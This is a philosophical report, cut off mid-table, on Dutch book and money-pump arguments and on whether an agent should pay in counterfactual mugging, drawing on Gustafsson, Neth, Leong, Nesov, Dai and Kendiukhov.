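Suppose an agent is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and also 60% confident that it will land tails. One ticket pays $100 on heads and another pays $100 on tails, and the agent values each ticket at $60. A bookmaker sells it both for $120. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent gets $100 back and loses $20 however the coin lands.

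The agent's error is having probabilities that add up to 120%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if an agent's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

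These results are about prices, and it takes a further argument to get from a guaranteed loss to irrationality. The risk of exploitation is a weak argument, because the agent might never meet a clever bookmaker and could decline to bet if it did. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that the bets can also run the other way. If the same agent *sells* both tickets at $60 each, it collects $120, pays out $100 and gains $20 for certain. If a possible sure loss shows that agents should obey the axioms, this sure gain, called a "Czech book", seems to show that they should violate them. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. An agent that obeys the axioms can then make sure gains too, for example by buying both tickets at $40 each, but only an agent that violates them is open to a sure loss.

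Patrick Maher argued that even if an agent's beliefs and desires commit it to taking the losing bets, it doesn't follow that the agent is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some reasons why it might not be. A small sure loss can be better than the chance of a large one, and a losing bet can bring something valuable besides the stake.

Many philosophers therefore treat the bets as revealing a fault the agent already had. Brad Armendt calls this fault "divided-mind" inconsistency, which means valuing the same option in two conflicting ways. The two tickets always pay $100 between them, but the agent prices them at a total of $120 when it considers them one at a time. David Christensen tried to remove money from the argument. On his account, the agent's beliefs sanction as fair a set of bets that can't all be fair, which is a logical defect even if nobody ever bets.

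The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds problems with both accounts. Someone who is only 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, because he hasn't heard that it has been proved, violates the probability axioms without giving anything two different values. Christensen's argument depends on the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs, so it doesn't isolate a defect in the beliefs. The entry still accepts the narrower conclusion that an agent's system of evaluation is self-defeating if the agent evaluates bets by its beliefs in the standard way and those beliefs violate the axioms.

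Armendt's account is the most useful one here because it lets us check whether the refuser has a divided mind. The refuser values a policy of paying at $4,950 before the toss and at −$100 after tails. This isn't a divided mind in Armendt's sense, because the refuser changed the valuation after learning how the coin landed, just as anyone would revise the value of a lottery ticket after seeing it lose.

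### Books spread over time

Since the refuser's valuation changes over time, a diachronic Dutch book might work against the refuser. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) defines this as a series of acceptable bets, offered at several times, that inflict a sure loss. David Lewis used one to defend conditionalization, the rule that an agent that learns E should set its new probability for A to its old probability for A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E).

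Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, works through an example. Aggu is about to watch two flips of a coin that he considers fair. If the first lands heads, he will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second will land tails. Before the first flip, a bookmaker sells him three tickets at prices that he considers fair (the sums here are a hundred times Neth's):

| Ticket | Price |
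|---|---|
| Pays $100 if both flips land heads | $25 |
| Pays $50 if the first flip lands tails | $25 |
| Pays $40 if the first flip lands heads | $20 |

Aggu has now spent $70. If the first flip lands tails, he collects $50 and is down $20. If it lands heads, he collects $40. He now thinks that a ticket paying $100 if the second flip lands heads is worth only $10, so he sells one to the bookmaker for that price. This also leaves him down $20, and the second flip can't change that, because if it lands heads he wins $100 on his first ticket and owes $100 on the one he sold. He could have worked out at the start that he would lose $20 however the flips landed.

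If Aggu had conditionalized, he would have asked $50 for the last ticket and broken even on average. Brian Skyrms proved that no such series of bets guarantees a loss for an agent that conditionalizes.

However, the argument counts at most against *planning* to depart from the rule. Bas van Fraassen observed that the bookmaker needs to know in advance how the agent will depart from it in order to set the terms of the early bets. If the agent changes its mind in some unforeseen way, nobody has a guaranteed profit. Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the argument also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Otherwise even an agent that conditionalizes can face a sure loss. The mugging meets this condition, because the coin can't land both ways.

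A more serious worry is that the method seems to prove too much. Van Fraassen constructed a similar set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who violates Reflection, the principle that your probability for A, supposing that you will later give it probability r, should be r. But there are good reasons to violate Reflection. For example, if you have taken a drug that will convince you within the hour that you can fly, your coming to believe it is no evidence that you can.

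Philosophers disagree about which Dutch books over time reveal incoherence. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that bets do so only if they would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for the probability axioms passes her test, the one for Reflection fails, and the one for conditionalization is left undecided. Rachael Briggs had proposed a test that the argument for conditionalization passes, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that it wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent.

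### When a loss in every branch is reasonable

Neth goes further and argues that a rational agent can make a series of choices that loses money in every branch. Beatrice watches the same two flips as Aggu. She plans to conditionalize, but she has seen her friends commit the gambler's fallacy and thinks there is a 10% chance that she will do it too if the first flip lands heads. The bookmaker sells her these tickets, again at prices she considers fair:

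| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays $100 if both flips land heads and she commits the fallacy | $2.50 |
| Pays $50 unless the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy | $47.50 |
| Pays $40 if the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy | $2.00 |

Beatrice has spent $52. If she doesn't commit the fallacy, she gets $50 back and is down $2. If she does, she collects $40, sells the last ticket for $10 as Aggu did, and is also down $2. So she loses money even if she reasons perfectly, just because she thought she might not.

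Lewis had anticipated agents like Beatrice, and he held that being unable to tell how you will respond to evidence is itself a kind of irrationality. Neth replies that how you will respond is a fact about the world like any other, and you can have evidence about it. Lewis also held elsewhere that an agent should give some probability to every consistent possibility, so by his own standard Beatrice should give some probability to making a mistake.

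Neth compares the first and third tickets to insurance. A homeowner in a wildfire area pays a premium and gets nothing back if there is no fire. If there is a fire, the insurance covers only part of the damage. The homeowner loses something either way, but buying the policy is still sensible. A natural objection is that the homeowner faces a threat from outside, while Beatrice could avoid any loss by not betting. But Beatrice can only control what she does now. Even if she declines all three tickets, she may still sell the last one too cheaply later. Neth imagines a man who suspects that he may burn down his own house. Burning it down would be irrational, but if he can't rule it out, it isn't irrational for him to buy insurance against it.

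This seems right, so we need to know what causes a sure loss before blaming anyone for it. Beatrice loses money because she reasonably doubts her later self. Aggu has no such excuse, because he knows what he will do and plans to do it anyway.

### The mugging as stated

A Dutch book catches neither side in the mugging itself, because the payer loses money only on tails and the refuser never does.

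A refuser could object that heads no longer counts as a branch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew counts a loss as sure if it occurs in every world that is possible as far as the agent knows. An agent that pays after seeing tails loses $100 in every such world.

A Dutch book is meant to catch an agent who accepts bets that each look fine but together guarantee a loss. Here there is only one transaction, and the payer knowingly accepts a certain loss of $100 after tails. Before the toss, nobody could have guaranteed a profit from the payer, since the predictor stood to lose $4,950 on average. The two sides already disagree about whether accepting the $100 loss is a mistake, so calling it "sure" gives the refuser no new argument.

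The argument for conditionalization doesn't count against the payer either, because the payer has updated its beliefs. Suppose that after the coin lands tails, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. An agent that hadn't updated on the result would consider this a fair price. An updateless agent declines, because a policy of buying such tickets on tails loses $50 on tails and gains nothing on heads. It pays the predictor only because the $10,000 depends on how it would answer the request.

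The refuser is just as safe from a sure loss, because it never loses anything in counterfactual mugging. The refuser conditionalizes and acts on the resulting probabilities, but Skyrms's theorem concerns bets whose payoffs don't depend on predictions of the agent, so it can't show that refusing is safe in every bet with a predictor.

### A contract to pay

An agent that would refuse to pay does have something to lose if it hears about the game early enough. The following example is original to this report. Before the predictor has modeled the agent, a firm offers to sell the agent a contract for $1,000. The contract will force the agent to hand over the $100 if the coin lands tails. The agent knows all of this and knows what it would do on tails without the contract.

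| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the contract, then pay | $9,000 | −$1,100 | $3,950 |
| Decline it, then refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Decline it, then pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

A refuser that thinks ahead knows that without the contract it would refuse to pay, the predictor would foresee this, and it would get $0. It buys the contract because doing so gains it $3,950 on average. CDT and EDT agree on buying, as they do on any commitment made before the prediction. An agent that would pay without the contract doesn't need to buy it, so it keeps its $1,000. The refuser therefore ends up $1,000 behind the payer whether the coin lands heads or tails.

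This comparison is harder for the refuser to dismiss than the $4,950 average. Leong objected that the average counts a branch the agent knows to be unreal. Here the refuser that bought the contract is behind on both heads and tails, so nobody has to weigh one against the other.

It still isn't a Dutch book, because the refuser makes $9,000 on heads. Adding bets on the coin at fair odds wouldn't make it one, because the refuser would still gain $3,950 on average and so couldn't lose on both heads and tails. Charging more for the contract wouldn't work either, because the refuser would have to pay more than $10,000 to lose money on heads, and the contract is worth at most $4,950 to it. A loss in every branch requires a bet with different terms.

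### Whether the contract is a money pump

The refuser seems to have paid for something it could have had for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) studies this kind of waste. It opens with an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean offers him the full professorship, then charges him $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship again. The academic ends up with his original offer and $60 less.

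An academic who knew the whole series in advance would stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson describes a version that works even on an agent with foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship in place and end the discussion. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a swap to the associate post, and if he refuses again, a swap to the assistant post. The academic knows he would accept the last swap, so at the second offer he would be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and would take the associate post. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so he pays. He could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

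The contract is even closer to another of Gustafsson's money pumps, which he uses to defend Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under the form of Independence he needs here, an agent that prefers A to B shouldn't prefer a gamble between B and C to a gamble between A and C at the same odds. Suppose an agent breaks this rule and holds the gamble between B and C. It foresees that if B comes up, it will swap B for A. It therefore effectively holds the gamble between A and C from the start, which it likes less, so it pays a small sum in advance to rule out the swap.

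The refuser also pays in advance to rule out a later choice of its own. Keeping the $100 corresponds to A and handing it over corresponds to B, but nothing in the mugging corresponds to C. In Gustafsson's case, C is the same whichever gamble the agent holds, while in the mugging heads brings $10,000 to an agent who would pay on tails and nothing to one who would refuse. Nearly everybody prefers $0 to −$100 and also prefers an even chance of $10,000 or −$100 to a certain $0, and these preferences are consistent.

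Gustafsson faults the structure of the agent's preferences, not its first payment, which may be the best thing it can do given those preferences. The refuser's preferences violate none of the axioms, so Gustafsson's argument gives no grounds for faulting them.

The contract doesn't violate his formal principle either. He calls a prospect a souring of another if it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Under his Principle of Unexploitability, an agent that knows what problem it faces won't choose a plan whose prospect is a souring of what it would get by walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. The principle applies only if exactly one available plan amounts to walking away.

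The principle doesn't apply, whether the exploiter is the firm alone or the firm and the predictor together. Buying the contract is a souring of paying without it, but if only the firm is the exploiter, an agent can walk away from it and then either pay the predictor or refuse, so there are two such plans. If the predictor is an exploiter too, walking away from both means declining the contract and refusing to pay. That plan is worth $0 in each branch, and buying the contract isn't a souring of it, because the contract brings $9,000 on heads.

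Gustafsson thinks it is too strict to fault an agent merely for choosing a plan that does $1,000 worse than another in every branch. He describes an agent that can keep trading for slightly more money forever, but has to give everything back and pay a penalty if it never stops. Whenever it stops, it could have had more by trading again, so even an agent with ordinary preferences can't avoid giving up a sure benefit.

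I don't think this helps the refuser much.

In the infinite case, every plan is worse than some other plan, but in the contract case, no plan does better than declining and then paying in both branches. The refuser's best defence is that this plan wasn't available to it.

### Planning around yourself or keeping to the plan

Whether the plan was available depends on how an agent should treat its own later choices. A sophisticated chooser, as Neth uses the term, predicts its later choices and takes them into account now. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would have chosen differently later without the plan. A naive chooser picks the best plan without asking whether it will stick to it.

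In the contract case, a naive refuser declines the contract because it intends to pay. When the coin lands tails, it changes its mind and keeps the $100. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets $0 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A sophisticated refuser buys the contract and averages $3,950. A resolute agent declines the contract, pays without it and averages $4,950.

The best-known defence of resolute choice is Edward McClennen's practical argument in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A sophisticated chooser plans around what its later self would choose, and it spends resources to restrict those choices. A resolute chooser avoids that expense, so it does better by standards both accept. In the contract case, it saves $1,000 however the coin lands.

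Gustafsson replies that resolute choice loses its appeal once someone explains how it works. Suppose the agent plans to pay, and the coin lands tails. If it still prefers to keep the $100, it pays against its own preference at the moment of choice, which he considers irrational. The agent had a reason to adopt the plan, since having the plan was better than not having it. But that reason no longer applies after tails, when the alternative to paying is keeping $100.

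Perhaps adopting the plan changes what the agent prefers, or makes it unable to refuse. Gustafsson answers that the agent then has an option the original problem didn't include. In the mugging, that option would amount to getting the firm's contract for free. If adopting the plan this way also cost $1,000, the agent would be in the same position as before.

The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because having once decided to do something is no reason to do it now. He also considers a weaker rule, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. In the mugging, that rule doesn't require the refuser to pay, because it prefers to keep the money.

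These objections are strong against an agent that updates, sees that paying is worth −$100, and pays out of loyalty to its plan. They are weaker against an updateless agent, which still ranks policies by the prior after the coin lands tails. Paying still ranks highest, so the agent isn't acting against its own ranking and doesn't need to value loyalty to pay.

To rule out this agent, Gustafsson would need what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that an option's rationality depends only on the parts of the decision problem that the agent can still reach. After tails, the agent can reach only −$100 and $0, so the principle implies that it should refuse. The principle is very plausible in his own examples, where what the agent would do in the part it has reached doesn't affect what happens in the unreachable parts. But in the mugging, what happens after heads depends on what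 the agent would do after tails. A payer can therefore accept the principle for ordinary problems and reject it here, and a refuser who relies on it has to explain why it should still hold when a prediction links the branches.

If rationality requires sophisticated choice, the refuser did nothing wrong by buying the contract. It knew it wouldn't pay otherwise, and $3,950 is better than $0. This fits Schwarz's view that an agent controls only its present act. If rationality requires resolute choice, the refuser wasted $1,000 forcing itself to do what it should have done anyway.

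The refuser's position resembles Beatrice's, but her excuse doesn't quite fit it. She pays to guard against a mistake, while the refuser spends $1,000 to prevent a choice that it expects to be rational and would still defend if it had to make it. Neth doubts that resolute choice could rescue Beatrice, because she lacks perfect control over her later self. The refuser can't blame a lack of control so easily, because only its own view that it shouldn't hand over the $100 stops it from doing so.

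Even if McClennen is right, his argument doesn't apply to the agent in Nesov's original problem. A resolute agent carries out a plan it has already adopted, and Nesov's agent hears of the game too late to have adopted one. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it doesn't need to have chosen its policy beforehand.

One could try to extend the argument with another of Gustafsson's principles, that there is no rational luck. If an agent's preferences would force it to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational even if the situation never arises. Under a similar principle for ways of choosing, if the refuser that bought the contract is irrational, so is the refuser that the predictor takes by surprise. But the refuser that bought the contract is irrational only if rationality requires resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects.

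## Whether refusal fails the agent's own preferences

An agent that keeps its $100 satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and nobody can make it lose money in the mugging as Nesov described it. A critic can still accuse it of something simpler, which is acting against its own preferences. The critic's argument has three premises:

1. The agent prefers more money to less.
2. Its preferences don't change when it sees that the coin landed tails.
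3. Before the toss, it preferred paying on tails to refusing on tails.

The critic concludes that if all three are true, an agent that refuses to pay on tails fails by its own standards.

Premise 1 is part of the problem's setup. If the agent also wanted to be generous or to please powerful beings, it might pay for that reason, but then it would be getting something it wanted for its $100, and there would be no puzzle.

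Premise 2 also seems true, but for a reason that doesn't help the critic. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introductory article on LessWrong, presents UDT as a remedy for desires that conflict over time, such as those caused by hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter discounts a reward heavily for a short delay from now, but much less for the same delay further in the future. He might prefer $110 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52 weeks, then a year later take $100 today over $110 next week. He has learned nothing surprising in the meantime, so the reversal must come from how he values the money. But the agent in the mugging has learned how a coin landed. It can want what it wanted before and still choose differently, just as someone driving home takes another route on hearing that a bridge is closed.

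That leaves premise 3, which is ambiguous. Before the toss, the agent prefers an even chance of −$100 or $10,000 to a certain $0. Ordinary risk aversion hardly affects this preference. An agent that values money by its logarithm, a common way to model each extra dollar mattering less, prefers the gamble as long as it owns more than about $101. But this is a preference between policies, and it doesn't imply that the agent prefers the act of paying $100 to the act of refusing if the coin lands tails.

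If premise 3 is about preferences between policies, it is true of nearly everyone. But an agent that has seen the coin land tails can no longer get the gamble it preferred, so refusing doesn't obviously go against that preference. If the premise is about preferences between acts, refusing would go against the preference, but an updateful agent never had it. The critic needs a reading on which the premise is true of an agent that refuses and still relevant after the coin lands tails.

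### Where the money has to be

Premise 1 is also less definite than it looks, because it doesn't specify which money counts. An agent that "prefers more money" could want any of three things:

| What the agent wants | If it pays on tails | If it refuses on tails | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in the branch that is real | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| The best lottery over branches, by the prior | An even chance of −$100 or $10,000, worth $4,950 | A certain $0 | Pay |
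| Good outcomes in all branches, real or not | −$100 on tails and $10,000 on heads | $0 on both | Pay, if the heads branch matters enough to it |

An agent that wants money in the real branch cares about lotteries only because it doesn't yet know which branch is real. Once it knows, it keeps its $100, but what it wants hasn't changed.

An agent that wants the best lottery still ranks policies by its prior probabilities after it sees the coin. It can do this without believing that anyone anywhere receives $10,000. If this agent refuses to pay, the critic's charge is correct, because the agent has chosen a policy that it still ranks below paying.

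Wanting a lottery for its own sake is a little odd once the result is known. Someone who pays the predictor could more plausibly say that they want money and that choosing the best policy by the prior is the right way to pursue it. But then the payer and the refuser want the same thing and disagree about how to choose, so the payer can't fault refusal for going against the agent's own preferences and has to defend the method directly.

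An agent that wants good outcomes in all branches cares about its counterpart on heads even though that counterpart doesn't exist. If it values a dollar in the unreal branch at w times a dollar in the real one, paying is worth $10,000w − $100, so it should pay if w is above 1%. This preference differs from wanting the best lottery, although both recommend paying, because the value of a lottery depends on a prior. If an agent's prior made tails certain, paying would be a certain loss of $100. An agent that wanted the best lottery would then refuse, but one that cared about the unreal branch for its own sake might still pay.

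### An agent indifferent to what didn't happen

Chris Leong used this last kind of concern to challenge the case for paying. He allowed that some people may care directly about their counterparts in unreal branches, but asked why everyone should. He argued that since we can imagine an agent that likes being hit on the head with a hammer, we can surely imagine one that is indifferent to things that never happen.

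In a later exchange he described the agent more precisely. It cares about its counterparts in other branches only to the extent that, for all it knows, it could be one of them. Before the toss, it takes both heads and tails into account. Once it sees tails, it knows it isn't the agent on heads, so it stops caring about that agent. Leong couldn't find anything inconsistent in this and asked why these weren't a perfectly valid set of values.

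Demski answered Leong with the principle behind his grocery store comparison, that stable preferences shouldn't reverse merely because a condition the agent had foreseen turns out to hold. The principle is sound, but the two cases differ in when the policy benefits the agent. Going to the store *if it is closed* can only benefit the shopper when it is closed, so learning that it is closed can't remove whatever reason he had for going. Paying *if the coin lands tails* benefits the agent only on heads, when the predictor rewards the policy. Learning that the coin landed tails therefore removes the only reason Leong's agent had to want to be a payer, and the agent had foreseen that the policy would be worthless to it in that case.

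Demski's point about regret still applies to this agent before the toss, when it would like its later self to pay. But that regret is about the agent's situation before the toss, and it doesn't give the agent an unsatisfied preference once the coin lands tails.

Leong pressed the point with a higher-stakes case, in which on tails you lose a hand, and on heads your life would have been saved if you were willing to lose the hand. It would be very tempting to keep the hand. Demski answered with a case in which someone is willing to risk great harm to save your life because they trust you to do the same for them, and you can now save theirs by giving up your hand. He thought this was a good deal even if you had never considered it in advance, because it could have been your life at stake. Leong replied that this argument doesn't work on agents that are selfish about unreal branches.

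Leong's argument is stronger, because refusing to pay after tails in the mugging harms nobody, whereas in Demski's case a real person who has earned your loyalty will die if you refuse. Many people would give up a hand to save that person without having any view about unreal branches.

### What the independence axiom requires

The refuser might also claim that expected utility theory supports refusal. The theory's independence axiom, which Gustafsson defends with a money-pump argument, seems to forbid an agent from letting one branch influence its preferences about another. If the agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer a gamble between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and a café tosses a coin to decide whether you get the drink you ordered or a glass of water. You should order tea, and you should still order it if the café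 replaces the water with champagne, because you will never get both the champagne and the drink you ordered.

Wei Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) gives the same rationale in terms of possible worlds. Only one world is actual, so what you prefer in one shouldn't depend on what happens in another. Dai worried that this rationale breaks down for indexical uncertainty, uncertainty about where or when you are in a single world.

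In his example, you are copied in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine, so you press C.

If we describe this as a gamble over who you are, the axiom requires the original's preference between vaccines A and B to stay the same whatever the copy gets. But it is better for the original to get whichever vaccine the copy doesn't. Changing the preference is sensible because both people are real and the goal concerns the two of them together.

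This doesn't yet help anyone who wants to pay in the mugging, because heads and tails aren't both real. In a comment under Dai's post, Nesov claimed that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". He imagined a coin toss that produces agent A in one world and agent B in the other. Suppose each agent can create either 1 unit of what it values itself or 10 units of what the other values (Nesov used letters instead of numbers). Before the toss, each can expect half a unit of what it values if both serve themselves, and 5 units if both serve each other.

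One commenter replied that this was just a Prisoner's Dilemma spread across two worlds, with nothing to make the agents cooperate. In the mugging, the predictor does provide a similar incentive, since it rewards the agent on heads for what it would do on tails. Another commenter objected that A can't produce anything B values in a world without B. Nesov answered that people care about worlds they are absent from. For example, you wouldn't accept a penny a day for life if it meant everybody else would be tortured after your death.

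This shows that being absent from a situation is no reason to ignore it. But the world after your death will be real, and Leong's agent could care about it a great deal. Nesov also accepted that his argument doesn't apply to an agent that places no value on events in unreal worlds. So the possibility of trade gives such an agent no reason to start caring about them.

### Whether the payer violates it

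Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) is a more recent defence of ignoring the axiom. Kendiukhov compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove before finding that consistent geometries could do without it. He relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what is still possible from there. The second property is called consequentialism, but it is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. Kendiukhov points out that an agent that sticks to its plans but gives up consequentialism can violate independence without being exploitable.

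Kendiukhov's main example of a reasonable violation is the Allais paradox. Most people choose a certain €1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also choose a 10% chance of €5 million over an 11% chance of €1 million. In each pair, the two options give the same result in 89 cases out of 100 (€1 million in the first pair, nothing in the second). In the other 11 cases, both pairs offer the same choice between a certain €1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million. The axiom therefore requires the same choice in both pairs. He thinks people are right to choose differently, because the 89% provides security in the first pair but not in the second.

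The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that getting nothing after giving up a sure million is more disappointing than getting nothing when you expected nothing. These are different outcomes, so people who choose this way aren't violating the axiom. Kendiukhov objected that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no choice could ever violate the axiom. We could similarly redescribe the mugging by saying that the payer gets "−$100 and a clear conscience" and prefers that to $0. That may be true of some people, but it changes premise 1, because they want something besides money.

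An agent that pays gives up consequentialism in Hammond's sense, because $10,000 that it can no longer get influences what it does on tails. But it can still satisfy independence, because paying and refusing give different results on heads and so lack the common component C that the axiom applies to. If the mugging involves no prediction, the two policies do share that component, and the updateless agent refuses, as the axiom requires.

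A commenter on the essay argued that, for UDT in general, an agent that follows a good policy may seem to violate independence if we look at its acts one by one, but can still satisfy the axiom when it chooses the policy. Kendiukhov agreed that the agent's preferences over policies could satisfy the axiom. He maintained that independence still fails for people's choices between particular gambles, which is where economists and financial advisers apply it.

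Elsewhere in the discussion he distinguished how to value a gamble from how to work out which gamble an act leads to, and said that his essay was about the first question. The mugging mostly concerns the second. A payer and a refuser could agree on the value of every gamble and still disagree about whether an agent that has seen tails is choosing between gambles at all.

Another reply made the same charge against the payer that the critic had made against the refuser. This commenter argued that an agent that gives up consequentialism forgoes money it could have had, because it makes a choice that satisfies its preferences less well than another choice open to it at that moment. The argument has the same weakness as the critic's, because an agent that pays would fail by its own standards if it wants money in the real branch, but not if it still ranks policies by the prior.

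Kendiukhov defended agents of this second type when Thornley raised Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice. He answered that an agent can prefer a whole course of action from the beginning, and that following it then neither goes against the agent's preferences nor requires changing them. This defense works only for agents that had such a preference from the beginning, so it can't show that an agent who refuses to pay has one.

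### Caring about branches that an observation rules out

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had earlier criticized expected utility theory much more broadly. In a December 2022 comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, a LessWrong discussion of AI risk, he claimed that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". His example was a passage by Yudkowsky defending consistent utilities, in which an agent sees how a coin landed, concludes that it now has a 90% chance of $5 million, and then considers only that chance. Garrabrant thinks that reflectively stable agents don't narrow their concern in this way, and that the discovery of updateless reasoning should have led people to abandon utility theory.

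Kendiukhov reads this as the same complaint as his own. He argues that updating on heads and ignoring tails means evaluating each branch separately, as independence demands. But in the mugging, an updateless agent that ranks policies by their expected money takes both branches into account and still satisfies independence. It rejects a different rule, that only reachable outcomes matter.

Garrabrant's claim weakens one defence of refusing. If the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility depend on the assumption that unreal branches stop mattering, a refuser can't cite them as neutral evidence for that assumption. But Garrabrant doesn't identify any preference that the refuser fails to satisfy. He rejects the assumption because, he argues, an agent that stopped caring about unreal branches wouldn't be stable under reflection, so the question is again whether an agent should still choose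 by the standard it would have endorsed before the toss.

The claim is also a problem for payers, because the $4,950 figure is an expected value. Nesov has argued that an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy. Since it has no other decision to be consistent with, there seems to be no reason for its preferences to take the form of expected utility. In the discussion that followed, Garrabrant suggested that such an agent could use any complete ranking of lotteries and choose the policy that leads to the lottery it ranks highest.

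Suppose an updateless agent ranks lotteries by their worst result. The worst result of paying is −$100 and the worst result of refusing is $0, so the agent refuses without updating on the coin. Few people are that cautious about $100, but the example shows that an updateless agent pays only if it also prefers the gamble to a certain $0.

Dai, replying to Kendiukhov, recalled that UDT came partly from asking what would happen without the independence axiom. He had written up UDT two months after his post on the axiom. That version still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, but Dai had called this a placeholder, and as far as he knew the problem was still open in 2026.

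### Four reasons for acting like an updateless agent

People who would pay often have different reasons, and some of these have little to do with what the agent wants. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) separates four. It starts with someone who isn't already updateless, so paying on tails looks like a mistake to them. It then describes what could still lead them to act like an updateless agent.

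| Reason | Could it move an agent that the predictor takes by surprise? |
|---|---|
| An earlier commitment to act as one would have wanted to commit | No |
| Concern for what happens in unreal branches | Yes under EDT, no under CDT |
| Suspicion that one is the predictor's simulation | Yes, even under CDT |
| Rejection of the other decision theories | Yes, if one adopts UDT outright |

This is the same commitment as in the argument about self-modification. The post describes it as relatively unproblematic, but the commitment gives a surprised agent no reason to pay. An agent that never made the commitment doesn't break it by refusing.

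Concern for unreal branches can give even a surprised agent a reason to pay, without the agent rewriting itself. If it follows EDT and cares about its counterpart on heads, it can treat its own payment as evidence that the counterpart gets $10,000. CDT doesn't allow this, because paying on tails causes nothing on heads. So an agent with the right preferences will still refuse unless its decision theory connects its act to the branch it cares about.

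According to the post, this concern might come from believing that the other branch really exists. Nesov made the coin deterministic to rule out such a branch. The agent would then have to care about something it is sure will never exist, and the critic can't assume that every agent that wants money cares about such things.

An agent that cares only about real money, and not about unreal branches, can still have a reason to pay if it suspects it is a simulation. Suppose it assigns probability s to being a simulation that the predictor is running after a real coin landed heads, and it cares about the original's money. Paying then gains $10,000 with probability s and loses $100 otherwise, so it should pay if s is above about 1%.

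That is a low threshold, but the post lists several complications. A predictor might use a rough simulation that doesn't behave quite like the original. It might also change what the simulation wants. To predict an agent that wants paperclips, it could simulate one that reasons in the same way but wants staplers, and so has no selfish reason to help the original get paperclips. An agent can also be Dutch-booked under some combinations of a decision theory and a rule for estimating which observer it is. Nesov's terms rule out the suspicion anyway. An agent that pays because of it has changed its mind about the facts, and an agent that believes the predictor and refuses isn't ignoring any of its own preferences.

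Finally, someone might accept UDT because the alternatives seem worse. They reject CDT for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT because it seems to advise against a harmless pleasure that is merely a sign of disease, or because it pays certain blackmailers. According to the post, though, this route is persuasive mainly because updateful theories depend on dubious reasoning about which observer one is. That may be a good reason to prefer UDT as a theory, but the argument rests on how the theories perform across many problems. Someone with the same preferences can be unpersuaded by it and keep the $100.

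Another post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that the puzzling recommendations would be easier to accept if we attributed them to something like cooperation with our past selves instead of to decision theory. It claims that the recommendations would stay the same. This does make paying easier to understand, because people often keep promises to themselves after the original reason has gone. But refusal would then be a failure of loyalty instead of a mistake about how to get money. And in Nesov's version the past self never heard of the predictor, so the agent would have to be loyal to a request its past self would have made but didn't.

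## A variant in which refusal costs money however the coin lands

An agent that only wants money in the real branch can refuse to pay in the mugging without acting against that preference. Leong wanted an argument that would persuade even this agent, and found one in a different bet, where refusing on both heads and tails leaves the agent with less real money however the coin lands.

The commenter cousin_it proposed the bet in December 2019, in reply to Leong's question about why anyone should pay. Leong replied that he had stumbled on the same argument that morning, and within days wrote it up as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. LessWrong's wiki entry on counterfactual mugging credits both.

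The predictor tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. On heads, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent can respond differently to the two results, so it has four possible policies:

| Policy | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average by the prior |
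|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on tails only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on heads only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

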